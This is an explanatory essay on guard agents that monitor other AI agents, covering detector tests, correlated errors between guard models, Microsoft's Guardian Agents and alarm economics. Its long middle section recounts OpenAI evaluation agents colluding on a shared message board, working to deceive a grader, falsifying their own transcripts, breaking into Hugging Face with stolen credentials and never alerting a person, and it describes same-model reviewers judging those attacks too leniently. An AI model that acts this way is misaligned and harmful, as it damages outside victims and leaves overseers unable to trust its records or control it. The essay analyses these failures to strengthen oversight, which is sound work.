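Identifiers are little help against an attacker who stays outside the market. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI. The connection emerged only when the two companies' separate investigations came together. An agent's victim sees what the agent does, and the company that hosts the agent's model has records of the account behind it, but neither can link the actions to the account alone.

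The paper proposes planting a distinctive signal where the agent will read it. If the company suspects that an agent sent the invoice, an authorised body, such as the police, could have the company reply with an invented reference code, then ask model vendors to search their records from the next few minutes for that code. In tests, this worked almost perfectly when operators weren't trying to evade it.

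A criminal could have software remove odd codes or reword incoming mail. To counter this, Chocron and colleagues put the signal in something the agent needs for its task, such as an unusual combination of topic and tone in a phone call, so that removing it makes the agent worse at its job. But the method works only if the vendor keeps records and cooperates, and it doesn't cover agents whose operators run the models on their own machines.

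### Sentinels and a coordinator

*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* describes a smaller system in which agents exchange messages in a shared conversation. Sentinels monitor the messages and report suspicious ones to a coordinator, which sets the rules and can quarantine an agent or revoke its access. A sentinel can be attached to one agent, check every message before it is delivered, or only monitor the conversation. A sentinel that only monitors sees the whole conversation without slowing it down, but it can't stop a message before the other agents read it.

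The design dates from September 2025, and a later revision of the paper tests a listener. The researchers had the language model Grok 4.7 write 500 attacks and 500 harmless messages, some of which quoted attacks to make the task harder. They compared four text patterns, a check for bursts and repeated probing, and two small language models. A combined system flagged a message if any of its parts did.

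| Detector | Attacks caught, of 500 | Harmless messages flagged, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 130 | 50 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 419 | 57 |
| Gemma with patterns and behaviour check | 419 | 84 |
| Qwen3 8B | 217 | 11 |
| Qwen3 with patterns and behaviour check | 276 | 58 |

The extra checks caught 59 attacks that Qwen3 had missed, but with Gemma they only added false alarms. Adding a guard helps only if it catches attacks that the others miss. Much of the difference between the models came from how they scaled their risk scores. When the researchers used half of the messages to adjust Qwen3's thresholds, the share of attacks it caught in the other half rose from 40 to 69 percent, while its false alarm rate rose from 1.6 to 4.1 percent.

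Half of the test messages were attacks, far more than most companies would see. If one message in 1,000 were an attack, Gemma's detection and false-alarm rates would produce about 136 false alarms for every attack it caught. A coordinator that quarantined every flagged sender would mostly isolate honest agents. Gemma also took more than nine seconds per message on a laptop, too slow to approve live messages before delivery.

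In a separate test on 100 longer conversations, the behaviour check caught 40 of the 50 hostile ones. It also flagged 25 of the 50 harmless ones, including every conversation in which someone had a good reason to repeat a question. Neither test covered collusion or other patterns across several agents, although detecting these was the main argument for a watcher that sees the whole conversation.

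The working agents in this design all have to trust the coordinator, though not each other. Whoever controls the coordinator can switch off a detection rule or quarantine an honest agent. The prototype's coordinator applies an explicit policy to the alerts, which should make it harder to manipulate than a model. But the alerts may come from a model, and unless the system verifies senders, an attacker could get an honest agent quarantined by sending malicious messages in its name. The coordinator may also choose the wrong response. Gemma detected 44 of the 50 identity attacks but labelled only 8 of them as identity attacks, so a coordinator relying on its labels might isolate an agent when it should have cancelled stolen credentials.

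### Harm that arises between agents

Critics of multi-agent systems object that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. Suppose a records agent updates a supplier's bank details whenever it receives new ones from the supplier's usual email address, and a payment agent pays only accounts on file. Each rule is reasonable, but if a thief breaks into the supplier's mailbox and sends new bank details, the two agents will pay the thief. A guard that checks only whether each agent followed its rules will find nothing wrong. Peters-Gill and colleagues' notification agent failed in a similar way when it obeyed a message from another agent that had also followed its program.

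Agents can also cause harm together without exchanging messages. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high just by observing the market. People who approve agents' work may also have trouble seeing what the agents are doing together. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, describe approval screens that show which tools each agent will use but never the full sequence across agents. They drafted their list of threats with generative AI and had an expert review it, so it is more useful for identifying possible threats than for estimating how often they occur.

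Connecting more agents also gives a fault more ways to spread. A language-model worm is text that gets an agent to pass it on to other agents. In a shared conversation, one message can reach every agent at once.

The generals knew how many of them there were, but online, one person can create many identities to outvote everyone else, which is known as a Sybil attack. Ten honest guards can't guarantee agreement by oral messages once an attacker adds five fake ones, because a group of fifteen can tolerate at most four traitors. Chan and colleagues mention someone who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from fake accounts.

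The market's designers have replies to these objections. Automatic circuit breakers could slow or stop trading when transactions suddenly multiply. A service could give agents a separate entrance and close it during an outbreak while people keep using the service. Agents might learn to stay just below a known threshold, so Tomašev and colleagues would keep thresholds hidden and change them. To counter fake identities, the market could count legal owners instead of agents and require a deposit for each identity. With a $96,000 deposit, five fakes would tie up $480,000. But tying agents to legal identities reduces anonymity, which whistleblowers may need, and Chan and colleagues accept that linking identities this way won't suit every use.

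Tomašev and colleagues also argue that transactions between agents may be easier to regulate than the hidden workings of a single powerful system. This is plausible for payments, which leave clear records, but less so for ordinary conversation, where a harmful instruction can look like routine work. A market fully closed off from the outside world would be safest, but the economic value of a market comes from affecting that world, and every connection that lets it do so is also a possible escape route. Many of the proposed measures are not yet fully developed.

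The market also needs some central infrastructure, such as the directory of identities. If powerful people or the agents took control of it, they could disable the protections or use them as weapons. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that those in charge must remain "accountable and incorruptible", which again raises Juvenal's question of who will guard the guards.

One way to reduce the danger is to divide central control among several organisations. Seven organisations could each run a coordinator and quarantine an agent only after following the Byzantine generals procedure. If any two coordinators failed or turned malicious, the other five would still reach the same decision. Somebody would still have to choose the organisations and make sure their coordinators didn't all depend on the same model.

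## Do guards fail or collude with the agents they watch?

Suppose two guard agents check the $48,000 payment and both approve it. Both may have missed the fraud, perhaps because the same hidden line fooled them. Or one may have detected the fraud and approved the payment anyway to help the finance agent finish its task. This is collusion, in which agents coordinate, with or without an explicit agreement, against the people they should be serving. The two problems need different remedies. Guards with different weaknesses are less likely to miss the same fraud, but collusion depends on what the guards are trying to do and whether they can influence one another.

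### When two guards share a blind spot

Suppose each guard misses 10 percent of attacks. If their misses are independent, an attack gets past both 1 percent of the time. Correlated misses make the second guard less useful. Let *p* be the share of attacks that each guard misses, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both guards always miss the same attacks. The share that gets past both is

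p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the overlap that chance would produce, and the second is the extra overlap. With *p* = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the total is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5 percent. The second guard now misses 55 percent of the attacks that get past the first, instead of 10 percent.

The effect of adding more guards depends on why their misses overlap. One possibility is a common cause, such as a trick that works on every guard of a certain kind. Let *c* be the share of attacks that fool all the guards, and *r* the chance that a guard misses any other attack. The share that gets past *n* guards is

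c + (1 − c)rⁿ

Adding guards shrinks the second term but doesn't change *c*. If each guard misses 10 percent and the correlation is 0.5, *c* is about 5.3 percent and *r* is 5 percent.

Attacks might instead vary gradually in difficulty, with none certain to fool every guard. An extra guard would then always help, though much less than an independent one would. The last column of this table assumes that the difficulty follows a beta distribution, a standard model for a probability that varies from case to case, with the same 10 percent average and correlation of 0.5.

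| Number of guards | Independent misses | Some attacks fool every guard | Attacks vary in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.3% | 3.85% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.3% | 1.3% |

The company can't tell which of the last two columns applies by testing only two guards, because both columns give 5.5 percent. It would have to test at least three. The 5.3 percent also stops being a useful guide to the company's losses once an attacker finds and repeats an attack that fools every guard.

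Guards can also fail together because they share evidence rather than models, for example when they all rely on a supplier's record that a thief has already changed.

### How alike models' mistakes are

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a test in which models screened job applicants' CVs. For the multiple-choice questions, they measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This excludes questions that either model got right, so two accurate models don't look alike merely because both are usually right. On one leaderboard, the models agreed on 60 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time.

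The overlap was larger for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also larger for more accurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed. A company that upgrades both its guards may therefore gain less protection than it expects, or even lose some. Suppose its old guards each miss 10 percent of attacks, with a correlation of 0.3 between their misses, so that 3.7 percent of attacks get past both. If the new guards each miss only 5 percent but the correlation is 0.8, about 4 percent get past both. These correlations are invented for illustration.

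Kim and colleagues' 60 percent figure can't serve as ρ in the formula. A guard that approves or refuses a payment can miss a fraud only by approving it, so two guards that miss the same fraud always give the same wrong answer. The company needs to know how often the second guard misses an attack that the first has missed, which exam questions don't measure. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, though some are closer to the truth and better models may choose them more often for that reason.

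Goel and colleagues used a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). It starts from how often two models agree and corrects for how often models of their accuracy would agree by chance:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement and c_exp the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 64 percent of the questions and give the same wrong answer on about 1.3 percent, so c_exp is 65.3 percent. If they actually agree on 80 percent, κ is about 0.42. The full version of κ uses the probability a model assigns to each option, not just its top choice.

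The researchers then had models judge other models' answers. One judge, Google's Gemma 2 27B, marked about 8,700 answers from each of 38 other models. The judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for each model's accuracy. A guard could show the same bias without colluding with the agent, because it would accept reasoning it might have produced itself. The study also found that mistakes grew more alike as models became more capable. Differences between models could also help with training, since a stronger model trained on a weaker one's answers improved more if their knowledge differed.

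### Whether variety buys independence

Kim and colleagues' evidence suggests that choosing a guard from another developer should reduce the overlap in errors somewhat, but good models from different developers still share many. Different training data might help more, but a company usually can't see what data a model was trained on, and developers use much of the same public text. The remaining option is to use a different kind of guard, and two tests from 2026 allow a rough check of whether that helps.

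The first is Anthropic's test of human testers and a reviewing model on the same dangerous commands. About 10.4 percent of the commands got past both, compared with the 9.5 percent expected if their misses had been independent, a correlation of about 0.09. The two failed almost independently, but that independence made little difference because the testers caught so few commands.

The second is the test of sentinels, in which text patterns and a behaviour check caught none of the 81 attacks that Gemma missed. If the patterns had worked as well on those attacks as they did overall, they would have caught about 21. They didn't, probably because attacks crude enough to match a text pattern were also easy for Gemma to catch. The same checks did help the weaker Qwen3. So a different kind of guard doesn't necessarily fail independently, and how much its catches overlap with a model's depends on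 the model.

The company should therefore choose its second guard by how well it catches attacks that the first one misses. Suppose the first guard misses 10 percent of attacks. If the second also misses 10 percent, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5 percent of attacks get past both. If the second instead misses 30 percent but fails independently of the first, only 3 percent get past both, even though this guard does much worse when tested alone.

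### How the Hugging Face break-in began

These tests assume that the guards are trying to catch attacks. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows what agents can do when they start working together for their own ends. OpenAI, whose agents carried it out, published a technical report. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For that investigation, two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from METR's report.

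OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes for ExploitGym, a test of whether models can use known software flaws to break into practice targets. OpenAI intends agents to stay isolated from one another in most of its training and tests. But these agents all used the same package service, Artifactory, and found that they could leave messages there.

This had started in training two months earlier. On May 12, an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed left a note on the service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and began writing their own. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that led the break-in. It found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed fairly constant but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, had risen sharply, so counting messages would not have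 revealed the change.

There were other warnings. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and OpenAI's staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the package service as a message board. The staff on call said there was no need to stop the run. Heavy traffic from the agents brought the service down on July 4, and responders then found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI replaced the service, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on July 7, but agents found a new way to leave messages the next day.

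Much of the motive came from faulty tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the code that would prove success, but they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected a grader to read their transcripts and reject any code obtained by cheating. They put a great deal of work into deceiving this grader, but according to METR, OpenAI had not set up that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the code.

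They organised this work on the board. When one agent was running out of computing budget, another took over its research, then assigned jobs to hundreds of others. Agents developed rules for claiming tasks and vetoing risky steps. After one accidentally impersonated another, they began to sign messages with cryptographic keys, and 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages by the end of July 13. Signatures can make a group of honest guards more reliable, but they worked just as well for agents planning a break-in.

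On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. The agents were looking for information about the grader there. On July 11 they found flaws that let them run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and within hours they reached private data and gained administrator-level control over parts of its systems. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions over the whole attack, most of which failed.

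### Who joined and who refused

About 1,200 agents used the main board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR found that more than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began joined it. Participation climbed from about 20 percent after an agent confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. A test of the same agents a day earlier would have found far less collusion. The Byzantine generals' method can tolerate at most 177 traitors in a group of 533, and more than 480 joined the attack.

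METR doesn't break down the roughly 500 agents that used the board but didn't attack. Many had probably stopped running before the attack or arrived after it had faded, since almost every agent present at its height took part. Agents on the board also had other projects, such as tampering with their practice targets or studying why their sandboxes kept restarting. So most of the agents that stayed out of the attack weren't protesting against it.

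Very few agents objected. One recognised that another agent's uploads were malicious and refused to take part. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen credentials. A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and asked the board for consent first. A fourth vetoed the email as social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and the third obeyed. This veto shows that agents could restrain one another, but it stopped only the email, and the break-in continued.

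No agent alerted a person. METR's search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to reach anyone and didn't look for one. One agent found a private key in some records and called for urgent containment, but only on the message board. A reporting channel might have helped, but it would have made little difference to the agents that treated the board as the proper authority.

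Many agents knew they were breaking the rules. One noted that the attack was outside its intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR had a model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the grader or access to it, 25 as following another agent's assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. Agents could have several reasons, and METR did not check the classifications in detail.

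Some agents helped the others by volunteering for experiments that could ruin their own runs, sometimes under pressure from recruiters. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated, then reasoned that its prospects were already poor and that the sacrifice was rational. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on a guard's self-interest, as one of Hurwicz's solutions did. A company might reward its guard for every fraud it reports, but these agents sometimes put the group's project ahead of their own scores.

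The case still can't show how often guard agents collude, because nobody had assigned these agents to watch each other. The agents on the board were also not a random sample of the tens of thousands in the test, since they mostly had tasks that no model had solved. About 95 percent of the attackers ran on a single research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration, and the rest ran on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR noticed that agents often understood one another's terse messages at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. A guard built on the same model might understand such messages just as easily, but the break-in offers no evidence about a guard from another developer.

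### What detected and stopped the attack

In two investigations, guards designed to stop attackers obstructed the people investigating them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted detection with first revealing the intrusion, and Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company used AI again to reconstruct what had happened. For the reconstruction, its security team first tried a leading American company's model, but the model's safety restrictions blocked the work. Hugging Face complained that such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It switched to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as Fortune (2026) reports. METR had a similar problem at OpenAI, whose filters against hacking interfered with the investigation until OpenAI let METR work without them.

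The attack continued after it was detected. It peaked on Saturday, July 11, and Hugging Face didn't shut the agents out until Monday, July 13. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

Most of the attackers had already stopped by then. A large share of the agents on the board stopped at once at about 01:30 UTC on Sunday, and all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators had stopped by early that morning. METR doesn't know why, but it thinks some outside process ended the runs unexpectedly, because the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline. The biggest drop in the attack may therefore have been unrelated to anyone's defences.

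OpenAI recognised its own agents' part in the attack a week later. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its data. On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Staff investigated and found Hugging Face credentials the agents had collected. On July 20 Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. OpenAI then stopped the evaluations, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and shut down the parts of the package service they used for messages. OpenAI does not say whether the monitoring tool used AI.

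OpenAI normally offers customers a guard called auto-review, in which a second model checks an agent's riskier actions before they take effect. It left auto-review and other safeguards out of the evaluation to measure the models' full abilities. Afterwards, OpenAI ran auto-review on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This is encouraging because it suggests that the lack of a guard model helped make the break-in possible. But the experiment was preliminary and tested OpenAI's own product, and the agents in those records had no reviewer to evade or recruit. Flags also have to lead to action, and the run continued even though the alert of June 27 had identified the message board nearly two weeks before the attack.

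In another preliminary experiment, OpenAI gave its models the instructions and scaffolding that customers' agents use. The models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1 percent of its earlier level. How likely an agent is to join an attack therefore depends heavily on how its developer sets it up, as well as on the model.

OpenAI concludes that companies need several overlapping, independent controls. The package service was a shared point of failure for all the sandboxes, and adding more sandboxes did not remove it.

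### When a model reviews its own kind

METR couldn't read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so it gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the attackers. This was an unplanned test of whether a model would protect other copies of itself. On the board, Sol agents had joined the attack, and METR found none that reported it. But the Sol agents reviewing the transcripts identified about 700 attackers. They may have acted differently because they were explicitly told to look for misconduct, though they also worked after the event and the attackers couldn't send them messages. Attackers can more easily reach a guard that watches agents at work, and the board's recruiters had already persuaded reluctant agents to give up their own runs.

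Sol's reviews were often too lenient. METR found that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an attacker proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The first reviewer failed to make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked a second reviewer, it said the first might have overstated the concern, because the attacker had approval from the other agents on the board. METR saw no evidence that either reviewer was lying, but couldn't rule it out.

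The reviewers may have shared the attacker's way of reasoning and honestly found it persuasive, as Goel and colleagues' judges might, or they may have favoured another agent. One way to find out which is to show a guard the same conduct several times and change only what it is told about who acted. A guard that misses the problem every time has a blind spot, while one that is harsher on a person or a rival developer's model than on a copy of itself is taking sides. Before relying on its own guard, the company could run this test on it with old invoices.

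Sol also missed some falsified records. In METR's first search for deception, it failed to notice that some agents had falsified the record of their own actions. A later search specifically for tampering found at least 96 transcripts with falsified entries, about 7 percent of the total, and METR knows that this search missed others. Asking the same model a different question is therefore an easy way to catch some of its misses. But METR thinks the remaining cases escaped mostly because the falsification was complex and ran in the background, where Sol had trouble following it, so rewording the question may not help much with those.

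The two reports seem to differ on how far the tampering reached. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive, but METR found altered entries in transcripts that OpenAI had given it. All the altered entries METR found were small experiments, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automatic grader rather than people. Still, a guard that relies on an agent's transcript may be reading something the agent has changed, and a second guard with the same transcript would have no better information. METR could sometimes recognise a falsified entry because the agents made no effort to disguise their reasoning and had described the trick there.

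## How much authority should a guard agent have?

A guard that can only raise an alarm depends on someone to act on it. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' message board about two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, and the staff on call let the run continue. A guard with the power to stop the run could have done so without their agreement. But that power is also dangerous, because the guard may use it by mistake or an attacker may take control of the guard.

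Giving a guard agent more authority lets it prevent more harm, but also cause more. In the invoice example, the guard might only be able to email the treasurer. With more authority, it could hold the payment, cut off the finance agent's access to supplier records, shut that agent down, or correct the records itself.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike, an American security company, caused the best-known accident of this kind, which involved no AI agent or attacker. Its Falcon program watches customers' computers for intruders. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where malicious programs have trouble hiding from it or switching it off. But a fault in the kernel crashes the whole computer, whereas an ordinary program usually crashes alone.

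On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent Falcon a new file of detection rules. The rules compared 21 values, but the program supplied only 20, so Falcon read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. Many crashed again each time they restarted, so technicians had to delete the file by hand from each one. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

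CrowdStrike had a program that checked such files before release, but a bug in the checker made it approve the faulty file. The company also sent the file to all its customers at once. If it had started with a small group, most customers would never have received it.

The deep access that made Falcon hard for attackers to disable also made its mistake very expensive. A guard agent with the right to revoke other agents' access could do comparable damage without touching the kernel. According to Infobae's *El plan de Microsoft ya suma 50 millones de agentes IA* (2026), Microsoft said in November 2026 that companies had more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its system for registering and managing them. If one kind of guard could stop all of those agents, a bad update that made it mistake 1 percent of them for malicious would halt 500,000.

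### Guardian Agents, step by step

Microsoft announced its Guardian Agents on 19 October 2026. They work with several other new controls, and the invoice shows what each one adds.

The system first has to find a company's agents, because it can't apply any of the later steps to an agent it hasn't detected. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft is extending its security tools to recognise 60 types of agent that run on employees' own machines, up from 25, and that it gives each agent an identity separate from that of the person who uses it. The company's records would then show that the finance agent, not the clerk who started it, tried to change the bank account.

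Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu* describes a Microsoft feature called Dynamic Permissions. An agent starts without any standing access and receives only what its task needs, for as long as the task lasts, and never more than its user has. A finance agent assigned to pay one invoice would have no right to edit the supplier's record, so the planted instruction would fail. The attack would get further if the agent had a broader task, such as processing the month's invoices and keeping suppliers' details up to date.

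Microsoft's system also keeps a risk score for each agent and updates it as the agent works. The score reflects what the agent can reach, how much damage it could do, and whether its actions still match what the user and the company want. The system also tracks where the agent's data came from, so if the finance agent had the broader task, the system could detect that it read a document from outside and then tried to replace a bank account that nobody at the company had mentioned.

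As the score rises, the system tightens its restrictions. It might first block the agent from changing records but still let it match other invoices to purchase orders. It would stop the agent only if it kept trying to make changes. The clerk would keep his own access throughout and could pay urgent bills by hand.

Containing an agent may require restrictions in several places. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at a May 2026 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) discussed how isolating one machine may not stop an agent that also has access to other tools and connected services. Someone may also have to revoke the agent's credentials. This is a good reason to give a guard authority over many systems, but a guard that can cut an agent off from everything can also do more damage when it is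 wrong.

The last step is human approval. The company decides which actions need a person's consent, and here the system would ask the treasurer, who could phone the supplier. But the system may ask her only if the risk score is high, and the score stays low if the attacker's change looks routine. The company can ensure she is asked, even when the guard detects nothing suspicious, by requiring her approval for every new bank account.

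### Which parts are agents

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, published an essay on AI safety a few days before the launch. He called for independent audits, prompt disclosure of incidents and an emergency brake for AI models, and warned against treating AI as "a set of nested black boxes", The Indian Express reports. His colleague Nadim Abdo adopted his principle that companies must separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it. In a post quoted by TechRadar, Abdo wrote that a model's controls must sit outside it, "where the model cannot bypass or tamper with them".

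CaMeL and Nvidia's OpenShell follow this principle strictly, because ordinary software makes the final decision. Microsoft's design follows it more loosely. All its controls sit outside the agent that the guard is watching, but some depend on other agents.

| Part of the system | What does the work |
|---|---|
| Register of agents and their identities | Ordinary software |
| Ban on exceeding the user's own rights | A fixed limit |
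| Isolated space in which the agent runs | A fixed limit |
| Risk score | Software that combines signals, plus a judgement of whether actions fit the user's intent |
| Investigation and choice of response | Guardian Agents, within the company's policies |
| Blocking an action or a connection | Ordinary software, once something triggers it |
| Approval of high-impact actions | A person |

The fixed limits cap what an agent can ever do, and the guards decide how much further to restrict it. If the guards fail, the finance agent still can't exceed the clerk's rights. But the clerk may have the right to change bank accounts, so this limit alone would not save the $48,000.

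Hayete Gallot, who runs Microsoft's security business, wrote that agents will "collaborate and collude with other agents" to reach their objectives, even if nobody has compromised them. She was explaining why companies need Guardian Agents, but she didn't exclude the guards from this claim, which gives a reason to worry about them too. She had explained in Microsoft's *Rethinking security for the age of AI* (2026) that Project Perception, the system behind the guards, uses a mixture of frontier models and specialised security models, and picks one for each task by quality, reliability, speed and cost. A company worried about correlated errors would also require the guard to use a different model from the agent it watches.

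Project Perception's agents also share one continuously updated picture of the company's systems. This saves them from gathering the same facts repeatedly, but a false entry, such as a supplier record altered by a thief, could mislead all of them.

*Microsoft’s Project Perception Announcement And How To Implement It Right*, by the technology research and advisory firm Forrester, warns of cascading failures, in which one agent builds on another's mistake. Forrester recommends that each agent in the system have its own narrow permissions and take no irreversible actions. Microsoft says it runs the agents with least privilege, logs everything they do, and asks for approval before critical steps. These precautions resemble the ones Microsoft recommends for the agents that the guards watch.

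### What Microsoft released in November

Microsoft put the system, now named Microsoft Perception, on general sale at its Ignite conference on 17 November. Some parts are still in preview, so customers can try them before Microsoft considers them finished. According to Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more*, the finished agents sort alerts, investigate attacks, write detection rules, supply threat information, and look for and rank weaknesses. The Risk Reduction Agent is in preview, as is a feature that temporarily changes network access and permissions around a vulnerable system. Some controls on companies' own agents, such as task-specific permissions and responses to changing risk, are in limited preview.

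So the finished agents mostly gather information and set priorities, while many of the tools for making changes were unfinished. That order seems sensible, but it leaves the case for fast automatic defence largely untested in this product. Montenegro (2026) had observed in July, in *Microsoft’s Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert*, that the value lies in autonomous action, which is where Microsoft keeps a person involved for now.

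Microsoft has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells agents, the system for managing them and the guards that watch them. It charges for Perception by use, so it may earn as much from investigating a false alarm as from investigating a real attack. Gallot's warnings may still be right, and the Hugging Face break-in supports them. But customers need figures on how often the guards miss an attack or stop legitimate work. In July, Microsoft advertised a score of 96 percent on CyberGym, but that test measures a different skill, finding inputs that crash a program.

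### A thousand false alarms

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 10 are malicious. A guard catches 95 percent of the malicious actions and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the rest. It then raises

0.95 × 10 = 9.5 true alarms
0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

The share of alarms that are real is

9.5 / (9.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.94 percent

The guard correctly clears 99.9 percent of honest actions, but more than 99 percent of its alarms are false. There are about 100,000 honest actions for every malicious one, so an error rate of 0.1 percent produces about 100 false alarms for each malicious action.

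These quantities are realistic for a large company. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* reports that BeyondTrust, an identity security company, counted about 1.28 million commands from coding agents in four weeks. A false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would produce about 46 false alarms a day. According to the same article, an AI laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. Each evaluation can involve many actions, so the rate per action would be lower.

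It would be a mistake to conclude that a guard with so many false alarms should never block anything automatically. Let *p* be the share of alarms that are real, *H* the harm that a block prevents when the alarm is real, and *C* the cost of a wrongful block. Automatic blocking pays, on average, if

pH > (1 − p)C

With *p* at 0.94 percent, *H* has to be more than about 105 times *C*. If each malicious action would steal $48,000, the guard saves 9.5 × $48,000, or $456,000. Holding a payment until somebody phones the supplier might cost $20, so 1,000 false alarms would cost $20,000, and the hold is worthwhile. Shutting down the finance agent for a day might cost $2,000 in staff time, so 1,000 unnecessary shutdowns would cost $2 million, over four times what the guard saves.

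The same alarm can therefore justify a hold but not a shutdown, which is the best argument for graded responses like Microsoft's. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also recommends automatic responses in tiers. But the averages don't account for a single attack that could ruin the company. A company facing that risk may reasonably accept many expensive false alarms to prevent it.

A second check helps by removing false alarms before anyone takes drastic action. Suppose the phone call confirms 95 percent of the real attacks and clears 99 percent of the honest payments. About 9 real alarms and 10 false ones would remain, so nearly half would be real. The gain would be smaller if the second check tended to make the same mistakes as the guard.

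The company could also limit automatic blocking to a risky class of action. Perhaps only 2,000 of the million actions change a bank account, but 8 of the 10 attacks are among them. At the same error rates, the guard would raise 7.6 true alarms and 2 false ones. Its false-alarm rate would probably rise, since an honest change of bank account looks much like a fraudulent one. If the rate rose to 5 percent, there would be about 100 false alarms, and 7 percent of all alarms would be real. That share is still several times higher than before, but the guard would not check the other two attacks.

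Attackers can also cause false alarms on purpose. If the guard stops the finance agent whenever the agent reads a suspicious instruction, a competitor who knows this could send an invoice containing a crude one every morning. The competitor would steal nothing, but the company would pay its suppliers late. If the guard held only the payment for the suspicious invoice, the attack would achieve very little.

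### Gartner's advice on guarding the guards

The term "guardian agent" comes from Gartner, a firm that analyses technology markets. According to IT Brew, Avivah Litan and other Gartner analysts wrote in a February 2026 market guide that such agents could introduce new errors and vulnerabilities. Gartner therefore advises companies to monitor the guards in real time and keep "immutable, timestamped logs" of what they do, a practice it calls "metagovernance".

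One way to make a log hard to alter is to chain its entries together. Let *e*ₖ be entry number *k*, and let *F* be a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes completely if anyone changes the text. The system stores with each entry the code

hₖ = F(hₖ₋₁, eₖ)

which depends on the new entry and on the previous code. If a hijacked guard later edits an old entry, that entry's code and every later one will no longer match. To hide the edit, it would have to recalculate all the later codes. The company can prevent this by sending the latest code every few minutes to a computer that the guard can't reach.

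Ordinary software can check the codes in such a log, so no other guard agent is needed. The log would give the treasurer better evidence than a weekly report that the guard writes. But it only protects an entry after the system has recorded it. If the guard falsely reports that the supplier confirmed the new account by phone, the log will preserve the false report, so the record of the call has to come from the phone system.

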